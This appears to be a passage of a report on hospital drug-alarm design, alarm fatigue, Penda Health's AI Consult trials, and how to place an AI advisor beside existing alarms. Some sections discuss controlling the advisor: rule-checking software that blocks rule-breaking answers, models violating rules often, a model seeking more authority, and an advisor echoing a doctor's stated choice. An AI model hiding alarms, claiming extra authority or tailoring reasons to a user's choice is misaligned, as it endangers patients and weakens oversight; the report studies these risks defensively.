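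The overrides there contain almost no information about which alarms matter. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alarms about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. If they had been checking whether patients tolerated the drug, they should have overridden a much larger share of alarms for patients who had taken it before, but the rates were 98.9% for those patients and 98.8% for the rest. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that prescribers may override most alarms out of habit.

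Even when clinicians distinguish between alarms, a filter trained on their overrides can learn their mistakes. In Nanji's outpatient study, clinicians inappropriately overrode about 53 of every 100 drug-interaction alarms. A filter that imitated them perfectly would hide all 53, yet score perfectly on any test that treated their overrides as correct.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) encountered this limit with alerts from a real corporate security centre. They tuned an AI agent on 100 past alerts in each of four categories and accepted only versions that missed no threats among them. On later alerts, the agent still caught every threat in three categories but only 81% in the fourth. "Threat" here means an alert that the centre's analysts had escalated. If an analyst had wrongly dismissed an attack, the agent was marked correct for dismissing it too, so it may have missed more attacks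 than these figures show.

Training can also make a filter worse at recognising unfamiliar dangers. Canale used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for correct verdicts. Before this training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples, instead of reinforcement learning, reduced the figure to 13%.

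A filter's mistakes can reinforce themselves. People can't respond to an alarm they never saw, so the next set of training records covers only the alarms the filter let through.

### Auditing suppressed alarms

To find these mistakes, a hospital has to examine alarms that no doctor saw. The software would need to store each one with its original wording, the time and the filter's reason for removing it. Pharmacists or physicians could then review a mixture of suppressed and displayed alarms and judge whether each patient had needed a response. The reviewers shouldn't know which alarms were suppressed, why the filter suppressed them or how clinicians responded, since any of these could influence their judgment.

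The hospital could then compare the filter's errors with its clinicians' past errors. If the filter has learned the clinicians' mistakes, the alarms it wrongly suppresses should mostly be of the kinds they used to override inappropriately, such as interaction alarms in the practices Nanji studied. If the errors are spread evenly across all kinds of alarm, the filter is more likely to be misreading records.

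Relying on random sampling alone would take a lot of work. In the worked example, the filter suppressed 571 alarms, one of them real. A reviewer who checked 100 at random would have an 82% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error at that rate, reviewers would have to check about 1,700 suppressed alarms, or 57 hours of work at two minutes each. It makes more sense to check every suppressed alarm in the few categories where a mistake could kill, and to sample the rest. Chen and colleagues propose checking a sample of the alerts their agent closes and retraining it if they find even one missed threat.

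Reviewers can also look for filtering errors by starting with patients who were harmed. For example, whenever a patient on warfarin has a serious bleed, the hospital could check whether the filter had removed an alarm about one of that patient's drugs. This would catch errors that a small sample misses, but only after a patient has been hurt.

The hospital could also show doctors a random 5% of the alarms that the filter would suppress. This would give the hospital new records of how doctors respond to such alarms, although experts would still have to judge whether those responses were right. In the worked example, doctors would see about 29 alarms on top of the 429. The hospital should always show the most dangerous alarms, as COMPOSER does with its highest scores.

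## When a warning should interrupt

After filtering out some alarms, the hospital has to choose which of the remaining ones should interrupt the doctor. Several hospitals have compared interruptive and passive forms of the same warning, and clinicians usually responded more to the interruptive one. But in one health system they responded more to a passive design, because it did part of the work for them.

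### Five comparisons

| Warning | What the researchers measured | Interruptive | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | Clinician decided to assess the patient | 42% | 4% |
| Heart failure | Patient left hospital on a recommended drug | 79.6% | 74.2% |
| Contact isolation | Physician identified a patient who needed isolation | 24% | 14% |
| Laboratory monitoring | Clinician ordered the recommended test | Not tested | No better than no alarm |
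| COVID precautions | Staff ordered precautions for an admitted patient with symptoms | 23% | 61% |

The widest gap comes from a randomised trial, *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025). It took place in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee that didn't screen every patient for suicide risk. At check-in, a statistical model used the patient's record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. The estimate was 2% or higher in 596 of 7,732 visits. In about half of these, a window opened to warn the clinician. In the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the window opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over them.

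Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 121 of 289 visits with the window and 12 of 307 without it. Their notes recorded an assessment in only 63 of those 121 visits, so the documented rates were 22% with the window and 4% without it. Some clinicians may have done the assessment without recording it, but others may have agreed to one just to close the window quickly.

A year earlier, with neither alarm in use, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of comparable visits, about twice the later rate with the passive alarm. Other changes between the two years could explain the drop. Some clinicians may also have learned to treat a visit without a window as low risk, because the software chose the form of the alarm for each visit and could show a window for one patient and only the side panel for the next. Walsh and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, an AI advisor that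 interrupts could make clinicians less likely to respond to an older passive alarm on the same screen.

The trial can't show whether interrupting clinicians prevents suicide attempts. The model's estimates implied about 19 attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days, but the records showed none. Either the estimates were too high for these clinics or some attempts went unrecorded.

The heart-failure comparison found a smaller benefit and many more interruptions. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) compares two versions of an alarm recommending an ACE inhibitor, a drug that makes it easier for a weak heart to pump. One version interrupted the doctor during ordering, and the other appeared in the sidebar of the record. Researchers assigned 958 hospital stays to one version or the other by whether the patient's record number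 was odd or even, which is close to random. The share of patients who went home on an ACE inhibitor or a similar drug was 5.4 percentage points higher with the interruptive version (p = 0.05). But a typical stay produced 14 alarms, and doctors responded to only 1.7% of the interruptive ones. At 14 alarms per stay, it took roughly 260 interruptions to get one more patient onto one of these drugs.

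Pevnick, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A Retrospective Analysis of Interruptive versus Non-interruptive Clinical Decision Support*, studied 42 emergency physicians at a large hospital that replaced an interruptive alarm with a passive one. The alarm helped physicians identify patients who needed isolation because they could spread an infection by contact. The physicians identified 24% of these patients before the change and 14% after. Physicians who had only used the passive alarm identified 7%. The earlier interruptions may have taught physicians what to look for, although the two groups could have differed in other ways.

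Some drugs require regular blood tests. *Impact of non-interruptive medication laboratory monitoring alerts in ambulatory care* (Lo, Matheny and Seger, 2009) found that passive reminders, which needed no response, did not measurably increase how often clinicians ordered these tests. A slide titled *Impact of Non-Interruptive Alerts* raises the question of whether the interface was at fault or passive alarms don't work. Clinicians may also have been ordering most of the tests already. *A randomized trial of electronic clinical reminders to improve medication laboratory monitoring* (Matheny, Sequist and colleagues, 2008) found high testing rates and no effect from reminders.

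*The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* (Steele, Eisert and colleagues, 2005) describes a primary care clinic in Denver where software began showing an alarm during prescribing. Clinicians ordered the relevant test 39% of the time before the change and 51% of the time after it. When the alarm showed an abnormal result for a high-risk or frequently prescribed drug, they abandoned 10.9% of orders, compared with 5.6% before.

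### A passive design that worked better

The COVID alarm at the University of Rochester Medical Center in New York State interrupted people at a bad time. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes a red window that appeared whenever someone opened the chart of a patient with a possible COVID symptom. It prompted them to order infection precautions, even if they had opened the chart for another reason or weren't treating the patient. The window appeared about 8,200 times a week, more than any other interruptive alarm in the health system.

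The hospital first tried adding a button marked "Not on Care Team". The button increased the number of alarms, because the window came back the next time the same person opened the chart. The team then required two symptoms instead of one. The number of alarms fell, but so did the share of symptomatic patients with precautions, from 23% to 14%.

Finally, the team removed the window from hospital wards, emergency departments and urgent care. Instead, when a doctor there ordered a COVID test and marked the patient as symptomatic, the software added the precautions to the same order unless they were already in place. The share of admitted patients with precautions rose to 61%. Outpatient clinics kept the window, and alarms across the health system fell to about 1,450 a week.

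The new design was passive, but it made precautions the default, so doctors now had to act to avoid ordering them. It also appeared when they were already thinking about COVID. The study had no control group, and both the pandemic and testing habits were changing, so the new design may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the result doesn't contradict the other comparisons. An interruption makes people notice a warning, but they may still be busy with something else or unable to act on it.

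Interruptive alarms also differ in quality. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* describes a randomised trial of two alarms that interrupted primary care clinicians when they opened the chart of a patient with heart failure. One was a standard commercial alarm, and the other was designed locally, based on recommended practice. Clinicians who got the local version prescribed the recommended drug significantly more often.

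A hospital could copy Rochester and add a clotting test, due in three days, to any order for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin. Doctors would then order the most important precaution even if they never read the alarm. But this wouldn't help a patient who should get a different antibiotic, and doctors might come to approve the combined order without considering one.

### Reserving interruption for severe cases

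Tiering sorts alarms by severity and lets only the most serious ones interrupt. The others appear passively or not at all.

Whether tiering helps depends on how much better people respond to the alarms that still interrupt. Suppose every alarm interrupts and doctors act on a share a of the real ones. The hospital then lets a share k of the real alarms keep interrupting and makes the rest passive, and doctors act on a share b of the passive ones. To catch as many real problems as before, doctors must act on a share

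(a − (1 − k)b) / k

of the real alarms that still interrupt. If they used to act on 20% of real alarms, half of those become passive, and doctors act on 4% of the passive ones, they need to act on 36% of the others. Tiering could still be worthwhile below that level if the interruptive alarms are the ones that warn of the worst harm.

Hospitals usually support tiering by citing *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009). According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians in that study accepted 100% of the most severe alarms where the software used tiers, compared with 34% where it didn't. That difference would easily pass the test above. But a hospital would also record a rate of exactly 100% if its software blocked the order, and the rate would then not measure how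 closely doctors read the alarm. The analysis was also retrospective, so tiering may not be the only difference between the two groups.

An alarm can be classed as severe and still be irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alarms that a large teaching hospital's software classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests most of the overrides were reasonable. A single pairing of two kinds of anticoagulant accounted for about half of the alarms. Many alarms were false because the software compared drugs given too far apart in time or ignored the patient's test results.

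Tiering also depends on how someone judges severity. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared three databases that rate interactions involving drugs like warfarin, and calls for a universal system of classifying severity. Until there is one, the database a hospital bought may determine whether the warfarin alarm interrupts.

Removing a whole tier of alarms may still leave many. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a medical centre that stopped showing drug interaction alarms below the "severe" level. The share of medication orders that raised at least one alarm of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%.

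Hospital staff don't always agree on what an interruptive alarm is for. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alarm successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety event. The clinicians who received the alarms wanted them to change treatment and improve patients' health. The researchers propose matching the degree of interruption to both the danger and what the clinician is doing. Severity tiers are based only on the danger. A severe alarm about a drug the patient has taken safely for a year may not need to interrupt a doctor who is dealing with an emergency.

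### Hard stops

Hard stops can change behaviour where weaker warnings fail, but they can also block treatment that a patient needs. The near hard stop on the warfarin combination delayed necessary treatment, so researchers ended the trial early. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that eight of 13 randomised trials improved prescribing, including one that ended early for such reasons. That trial is also the only one of the 13 that the review lists as failing to benefit patients, although ten didn't report patient outcomes.

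A prescribing alarm can therefore look successful because doctors obey it, while it harms patients. Combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, as in the running example, is usually a bad idea. But trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the standard treatment for a dangerous form of pneumonia in people with weakened immune systems, and some of them take warfarin. A doctor treating one of these patients needs a quick way past the alarm.

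Blocking a task is safer when the task can wait. One hard stop delayed paperwork rather than treatment by blocking clinicians when they tried to close the chart of a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure who wasn't taking a recommended drug. At clinics with this alarm, prescribing at relevant visits rose from 11.5% to 22.2%, a change about 12 percentage points greater than at other clinics. But only clinics that also had a pharmacist-led programme improved significantly, so the alarm may have achieved little without staff to help.

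How often a warning interrupts also matters. One research team, in a review of hard-stop studies covered by TechTarget, said clinicians accepted its hard stops because they appeared so rarely. The reviewers warned that hospitals need to test hard stops with users and look for harm.

### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

AI Consult, the AI advisor in Penda Health's Kenyan clinics, sorts its own warnings into three colour-coded tiers. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician can choose to open. Only red opens a window automatically. A clinician who has acknowledged a red warning can still leave the diagnosis or prescription unchanged, so it isn't a hard stop.

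The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't act on correct advice. In the second version, the software sends the record to the model each time a clinician finishes an important field, such as diagnosis or medications. Penda had considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often told the patient the plan and found it awkward to change.

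Korom and colleagues describe how easily such a system can interrupt clinicians needlessly. In one early design, acknowledging a red window counted as finishing a field, which triggered another check and sometimes another window. The engineers fixed this before clinicians used the tool with patients. Early tests also showed that clinicians waited after each step in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick to show that the check was over.

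Penda sets the thresholds in the model's written instructions, using examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red result because a clinician can't assess the patient properly without them. Penda relaxed the rules for incomplete medical histories because the model was interrupting clinicians for details they had no time to collect.

In the 2025 quality-improvement study, independent physicians rated visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. Their ratings mostly matched the colours:

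| Final colour for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A red result is therefore informative, but a green one is only weak reassurance. Physicians found a treatment error in a third of visits where the tool's final result for treatment was green. The physicians were strict, though, and two rating the same visit often disagreed on whether there was an error. For diagnostic tests, the colours didn't distinguish good visits from bad ones at all.

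### Getting clinicians to act on red warnings

Penda tracked how often clinicians ignored red warnings using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last rating of at least one part of the visit was red. For comparison, the tool also checked the records of clinicians without access and stored its ratings without displaying them.

At first, the warnings made little difference. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended in red. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings, judged them generally sound, and started a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly coaching. Managers used real cases in training sessions, praised clinicians who used the tool well, and told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how they ranked against their peers. They also coached clinicians to write notes during the visit,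 because some had been recording prescriptions after patients had gone to collect them.

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Coaching can't explain the whole drop, because engineers had also cut the tool's average response time to under three seconds and made its warnings more reliable. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could easily have been chance, and 13% in the seven weeks of the campaign. Among the clinicians who ignored red warnings most, the rate started to worsen again towards the end.

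One weakness of the left-in-red rate as a target is that the same AI raises the warning and decides whether the clinician has resolved it, based only on what the clinician writes. A clinician could turn a red warning yellow or green by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care. Notes were longer in the AI group, with a median of 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 in the group without AI. The independent physicians also judged visits from those notes, so some of the measured improvement may be better documentation.

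Managers can also draw attention away from things they don't measure. A clinician who knows their manager ranks responses to the AI has a reason to deal with its warnings first. Korom and colleagues do not report whether responses to Penda's older rule-based reminders changed during the campaign.

### Two deaths

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician didn't have access to AI Consult. The tool was running silently in the background and had produced several red warnings that recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The tool raised several red warnings that recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen.

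Reviewers thought both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had received and followed the advice. The infant died early in the first month, when the interruptive red warnings didn't always appear and the software wasn't yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw the warnings.

The reports contained no cases of harm caused by the tool's advice, but in three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one, a clinician gave a woman in her first trimester a drug she shouldn't have taken. A conventional alarm could catch this kind of error by checking the prescription against a list of drugs to avoid in pregnancy, if the record showed she was pregnant.

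### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested the tool with less encouragement from managers. They added no incentives or enforcement to make clinical officers act on its advice. Clinical officers are the mid-level practitioners who run most visits. Each of the 103 officers in the trial had the tool throughout or not at all.

As reported earlier, the raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. Adjustment mattered because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

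Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which few safety tools achieve. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. In this trial, 14 patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. An independent review attributed none of the serious events to the tool.

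The benefit may have been lost in the clinical officers' decisions. In the review of 1,000 red warnings, experts judged about 92% of the advice sound but considered the clinical officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

Ignored warnings can't account for all of these unjustified decisions. Clinical officers rejected the advice completely in 232 cases and followed it fully in 195. Even if all of those decisions were unjustified, at least 289 of the 573 cases of partial compliance must have been unjustified too. The true number is probably higher, since full compliance with good advice should usually be justified. Partial compliance was therefore often not enough. A red warning may recommend several changes, and a clinician might order the recommended test but still prescribe the unnecessary antibiotic.

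This is evidence that people can disregard many AI warnings even when the advice is good and the screen forces them to acknowledge it. Frequency may be part of the reason. Penda had reserved red for critical problems, yet clinicians still got a red window in more than a third of visits at the end of the 2025 study. The suicide-risk alarm, by comparison, applied to 8% of visits. Experience may teach doctors to override a prescribing alarm that is right 9% of the time, but that doesn't explain Penda's results well, because its advice was good.

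In the 2025 survey, some clinicians also complained of alarm fatigue, recommendations that kept changing, and advice that ignored which drugs were available locally. One reported getting red warnings for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient vomited everything. Neither study compared interruptive and passive versions of the same advice, so it isn't clear how much effect the red window itself had.

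The experts reviewed only the AI's own warnings, so the results can't show what happens to older alarms. A clinical officer who dismisses an AI warning might dismiss a drug alarm just as quickly, or might take the drug alarm more seriously because it is rarer. The tool also ran on GPT-4o, which is well behind today's best models, and clinical officers might follow better advice more often.

### Competing for the same attention

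When researchers measured how long alarms stayed open, doctors and other prescribers closed most of them in under three seconds. Prescribers typically spent a total of 49 seconds a month on inpatient alarms and 28 seconds on outpatient ones, so shortening an alarm's text will save little time. The bigger problem is that people must stop what they are doing, decide whether the alarm matters, and then find their place again. If most alarms don't matter, people learn to close each one before deciding whether it does.

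An AI advisor's interruptions add to this burden. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day and gets a red window in 40% of visits would have at least ten extra interruptions a day. In the study by Ancker and colleagues described earlier, each additional reminder per visit lowered by about 30% the odds that clinicians would accept any given reminder. If the same applied to an advisor's windows and the older alarms, an extra 0.4 windows per visit would multiply the odds by 0.7 to the power of 0.4, or about 0.87. Doctors who used to act on 20% of real prescribing alarms would then act on about 18%, which is about 17 of the 95 real alarms in the original example instead of 19.

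The advisor would reduce harmful orders overall if its windows led doctors to stop more than two others. A good advisor could probably do that, but doctors would still miss hazards that the older alarms had already detected. The estimate is rough because it applies a pattern from reminders about routine care to a different kind of warning. The effect might be larger if the advisor's window looked like the prescribing alarm's, since a doctor could get used to closing both with the same click.

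Interruptions can also take time from the rest of the visit. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool ran many checks. Korom and colleagues believe that clinicians spent the extra time acting on its advice, which is what Penda wanted. In the randomised trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, perhaps because clinicians spent less time on warnings when nobody pressed them to respond.

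The greatest risk to the warfarin alarm may be a mismatch between the two products. If the advisor opens a window to report an incomplete medical history while the older software marks the interaction with a yellow line, the doctor has to deal with the less dangerous problem first, even if each product follows its own severity tiers correctly. To avoid this, a hospital would need a single ranking of hazards for both systems, and perhaps a limit on how often the advisor can interrupt. When both systems detect the same interaction, one window could show the alarm's original wording above the advisor's explanation, so that the doctor is interrupted only once.

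## Designing and testing an advisor that works beside a live alarm

Doctors close most prescribing alarms in under three seconds, so an explanation that takes four seconds to appear will often come too late. The sequence below is one way to present the alarm and the advisor's text in the warfarin case. It assumes the hospital has already limited the alarm to patients at real risk and decided that it should interrupt.

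| Moment | On the doctor's screen |
|---|---|
| Before the order | The advisor is writing its treatment plan. A strip that only alarms can use shows that interaction checks are running. |
| 0 seconds | The doctor selects trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and the rule fires. The alarm appears in the strip, with its own sound and exact wording. The advisor stops adding text. |
| Until the doctor answers | The alarm offers three choices: change the antibiotic, keep it and order a clotting test, or keep it with no other change. |
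| After the answer | The advisor comments below the alarm in a sentence or two. If it disagrees, it gives a reason that the doctor can check on the same screen. |
| Until the doctor signs | The alarm's wording stays visible, and the doctor can still change the answer. |
| If the advisor fails | The alarm works as before, and the advisor's panel shows that it is offline. |

Nobody has tested this whole sequence, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

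| Rule | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved place and sound for alarms | Inferred from control-room practice | Screen space, and a noise that patients hear |
| Alarm's exact wording before any commentary | Inferred from an experiment with shoppers | Doctors first see the terse text they are used to dismissing |
| Advisor pauses during an alarm | Untested | Interrupts reading, often for a false alarm |
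| Doctor answers before the advisor comments | Tested with AI advice, with mixed results, but not with alarms | Time and annoyance |
| Advisor cannot dismiss an alarm | Inferred from studies of filters | False alarms remain |
| Advisor states disagreement openly, with reasons | Untested beside alarms | A wrong reason may persuade |
| Limit on the advisor's own interruptions | Inferred from studies of reminders | Doctors may miss some good warnings |
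| Alarms work without the advisor | Engineers can test the software, but the effect on doctors is untested | Two systems to maintain |

### Giving the alarm its own place

Control rooms have long given their most important alarms a fixed position. EPRI's *Advanced Control Room Alarm System*, guidance from the US electricity industry's research institute, calls such alarms "spatially dedicated, continuously visible". Operators learn where to look and can see whether an alarm is on without opening another page.

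*Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets similar rules for Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory. Safety alarms must stay prominent until an operator acknowledges them. Each message must begin in plain language, with any error code after it, and identify the data that triggered the alarm. The display must also have a "heartbeat", a sign that it is still receiving live data. The guide doesn't report experiments showing how much each of these engineering requirements helps.

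A warfarin alarm written this way might read: "This antibiotic can cause serious bleeding in patients taking warfarin. Last clotting test: 19 days ago." Pharmacists would write and approve the wording, and the advisor couldn't edit it. The heartbeat would help a doctor distinguish an order with no known interaction from one the software never checked. A sound is harder to justify in a consulting room, and doctors would soon learn to ignore it if most alarms were false. It makes sense only for the few alarms in the hospital's most serious tier.

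### Original wording first

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested whether online shoppers are influenced by the order in which they see an AI summary and customer reviews. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with an AI summary of customer opinion and a set of real reviews. The summary moved people's attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction on a five-point scale if they saw it first, but only about 0.4 points if they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order.

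If the alarm's text works like the reviews, the advisor's commentary will sway doctors less when they read the alarm first. The experiment also suggests that doctors may not notice when the advisor has swayed them. In more than a quarter of cases, people ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had influenced them more.

But in the warfarin case the doctor was already reading the advisor's plan when the alarm fired, and rearranging the alarm window can't change that. The reviews still changed people's minds when they came second, which is encouraging, but they were detailed accounts from other customers, while the doctor has seen the alarm's text many times before.

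The pause is meant to keep the plan from distracting the doctor from the alarm. Similarly, an air traffic controller must stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a collision alarm. Suppose the pause and the required answer take a doctor five seconds longer than clicking past the alarm. At the original 9% positive predictive value, this would add almost a minute of doctors' time for each real alarm. If half the alarms were real, it would add ten seconds.

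### Making the doctor decide first

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three on 199 online workers, who had to identify and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

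| When the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Designs that forced people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost to the AI's errors. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so delaying the advice may help as much as making people commit to an answer first. People tended to do best when the advice was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chooses software by asking its staff may pick a design that protects less against the AI's errors.

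Results from medicine are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 US doctors. Those who saw a GPT-4 system's diagnosis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the others.

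In that trial, the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group of doctors using it, so doctors usually gained by following it. Deciding first is meant to protect against cases in which the advisor is wrong, and the trial didn't report those cases separately.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the order affected the AI's analysis. When doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't been given them. An advisor that is told a doctor kept the antibiotic might likewise produce reasons for keeping it. The software should therefore have the advisor write its comment before the doctor answers, and show it afterwards.

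The advisor could also rely too much on the alarm system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) investigates whether language models trust a conventional checking tool too readily when looking for security flaws in code, and tries making the model commit to a verdict first. Similarly, a prescribing advisor could check for drug interactions itself before receiving any alarms. Otherwise, it may stay silent only because the alarm did, and the doctor may think two independent checks found no problem.

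Another drawback of making doctors answer first is that those who need an explanation get it only after choosing. This seems acceptable for a few severe alarms if changing the answer takes one click. For the many weaker alarms, answering first would probably cause more irritation than careful thought.

### Disagreement and interruptions

The advisor will sometimes be right when it contradicts an alarm, and withholding its output in those cases would deprive the doctor of useful information. But if the advisor explains its disagreement, even a wrong explanation may persuade the doctor, as the citations did with many of the physicians in Chanda's experiment.

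*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. The advisor should therefore give reasons that are quick to check. "The patient has a clotting test booked for Thursday" takes a second to check if the booking is displayed beside it, while checking "The bleeding risk is acceptable given the overall clinical picture" would require reassessing the patient. If the advisor has no reason that is quick to check, it should state that it disagrees but can't point to evidence in the record.

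The hospital also needs to limit how often the advisor interrupts, since each additional reminder seems to make doctors less likely to accept the others. One interruption per visit is a reasonable starting point, though no study supports that specific limit. Under this limit, an advisor that had already interrupted to ask for a missing temperature would have to show its next warning without interrupting, even if that warning was more important. To avoid this, the advisor could interrupt only for warnings in the hospital's top tier.

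### Enforcing the rules with simpler software

Telling a language model never to hide an alarm doesn't guarantee that it won't. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a stricter approach, in which conventional software checks every answer against 15 fixed rules. One rule blocks an answer if the model has looked up the wrong patient's record. Another stops the model from recommending treatment when it has flagged required information as missing. The software can pass an answer, send it back for correction, block it or refer it to a clinician.

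Without supervision, the five models tested broke the rules in 6.5% to 72.5% of cases. When the software could withhold an answer and refer the user to a clinician, violations reached the user in at most 6% of cases. Without that option, the figure ranged from 0% to about 50%, depending largely on the model. The weakest model met the standard only because the software withheld nearly half or more of its answers. The researchers warn that so many referrals could also cause alert fatigue.

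Fixed rules also can't judge clinical reasoning. An emergency physician reviewed 30 answers that had passed every check and rated five potentially harmful. All five involved faulty clinical reasoning, such as misreading a laboratory result or recommending an inappropriate drug. The study also cites a test in which every language model tested missed a critical interaction between two heart drugs, metoprolol and verapamil. That failure is a good reason to keep the existing interaction table running, even beside an advisor that reasons well.

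In the warfarin case, the rules could be simple. The advisor's software would have no command for closing, editing or delaying an alarm. If a plan recommended a drug with an active alarm, the screen would have to show the alarm's wording with the plan. These rules would work whether or not the model understood warfarin, but they wouldn't stop it from giving a bad reason to ignore the alarm.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating AI advice in industrial plants, defines a similar advisory role. In this role, the model may explain, prioritise, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but may not issue instructions that operate the plant directly. Its authority can be reduced in abnormal conditions, but the model's claim to need more is not grounds for increasing it. A proposal that fails any hard safety check gets no overall score, so good performance elsewhere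 can't compensate. A hospital buying an advisor could likewise reject any product that hid even one test alarm, however good its treatment plans were.

### Why asking doctors isn't enough

After installing all this, a hospital might get misleading answers if it asked doctors whether they felt more alert to danger, for reasons that Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety Nudges*. They gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that sent each chatbot reply to a second AI model, by default from a different company, to check for problems such as invented facts and overconfidence. For the first week, the extension recorded the results without showing them. In the second, it put a small marker under each reply, which users could open or ignore.

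Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But in their next message, they challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for sources after 10.8% of the visible warnings, compared with 8.7% of the hidden ones, and the difference was not significant. They also reported doing several kinds of checking less in the second week, although only one of the five declines was significant.

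Some users said they felt more comfortable trusting replies that had no warning. The extension encouraged this by displaying "No issues detected" under those replies. A prescribing advisor should instead state what it did and did not check, for example "Checked dose and allergies. Did not check interactions."

The study had no control group, and people type follow-up questions for many reasons, so it may have missed a real change. The researchers also paid participants to rate the warnings, which probably made them more attentive than usual. About 31% of replies in the second week included a distinct new warning, a rate that would quickly tire a doctor. Still, recording a tool's output before anyone sees it is a good way to get a baseline, and a trial of an advisor could do this too.

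### The missing trial

The trial would divide doctors into four groups. Half the doctors would have the advisor and half wouldn't, and in each half, some would see the hospital's ordinary alarm display and the others the protected display described above. Comparing doctors with and without the advisor on the ordinary display would show whether the advisor makes them respond less to alarms. Comparing the two displays among doctors who have the advisor would show whether the protective rules help. Comparing the displays among doctors without the advisor would show whether the new display improves responses even when there is no advisor.

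The hospital should assign doctors to groups at random and not let them switch the advisor on and off. Otherwise, doctors may use it only for certain cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations that the AI had marked normal, then moved to other software for the rest. The AI's result therefore partly determined which examinations counted as AI-assisted, and the researchers had to change their analysis. Each doctor should also keep the same display throughout, since someone who sees both might learn to treat the quieter one as a sign of low risk.

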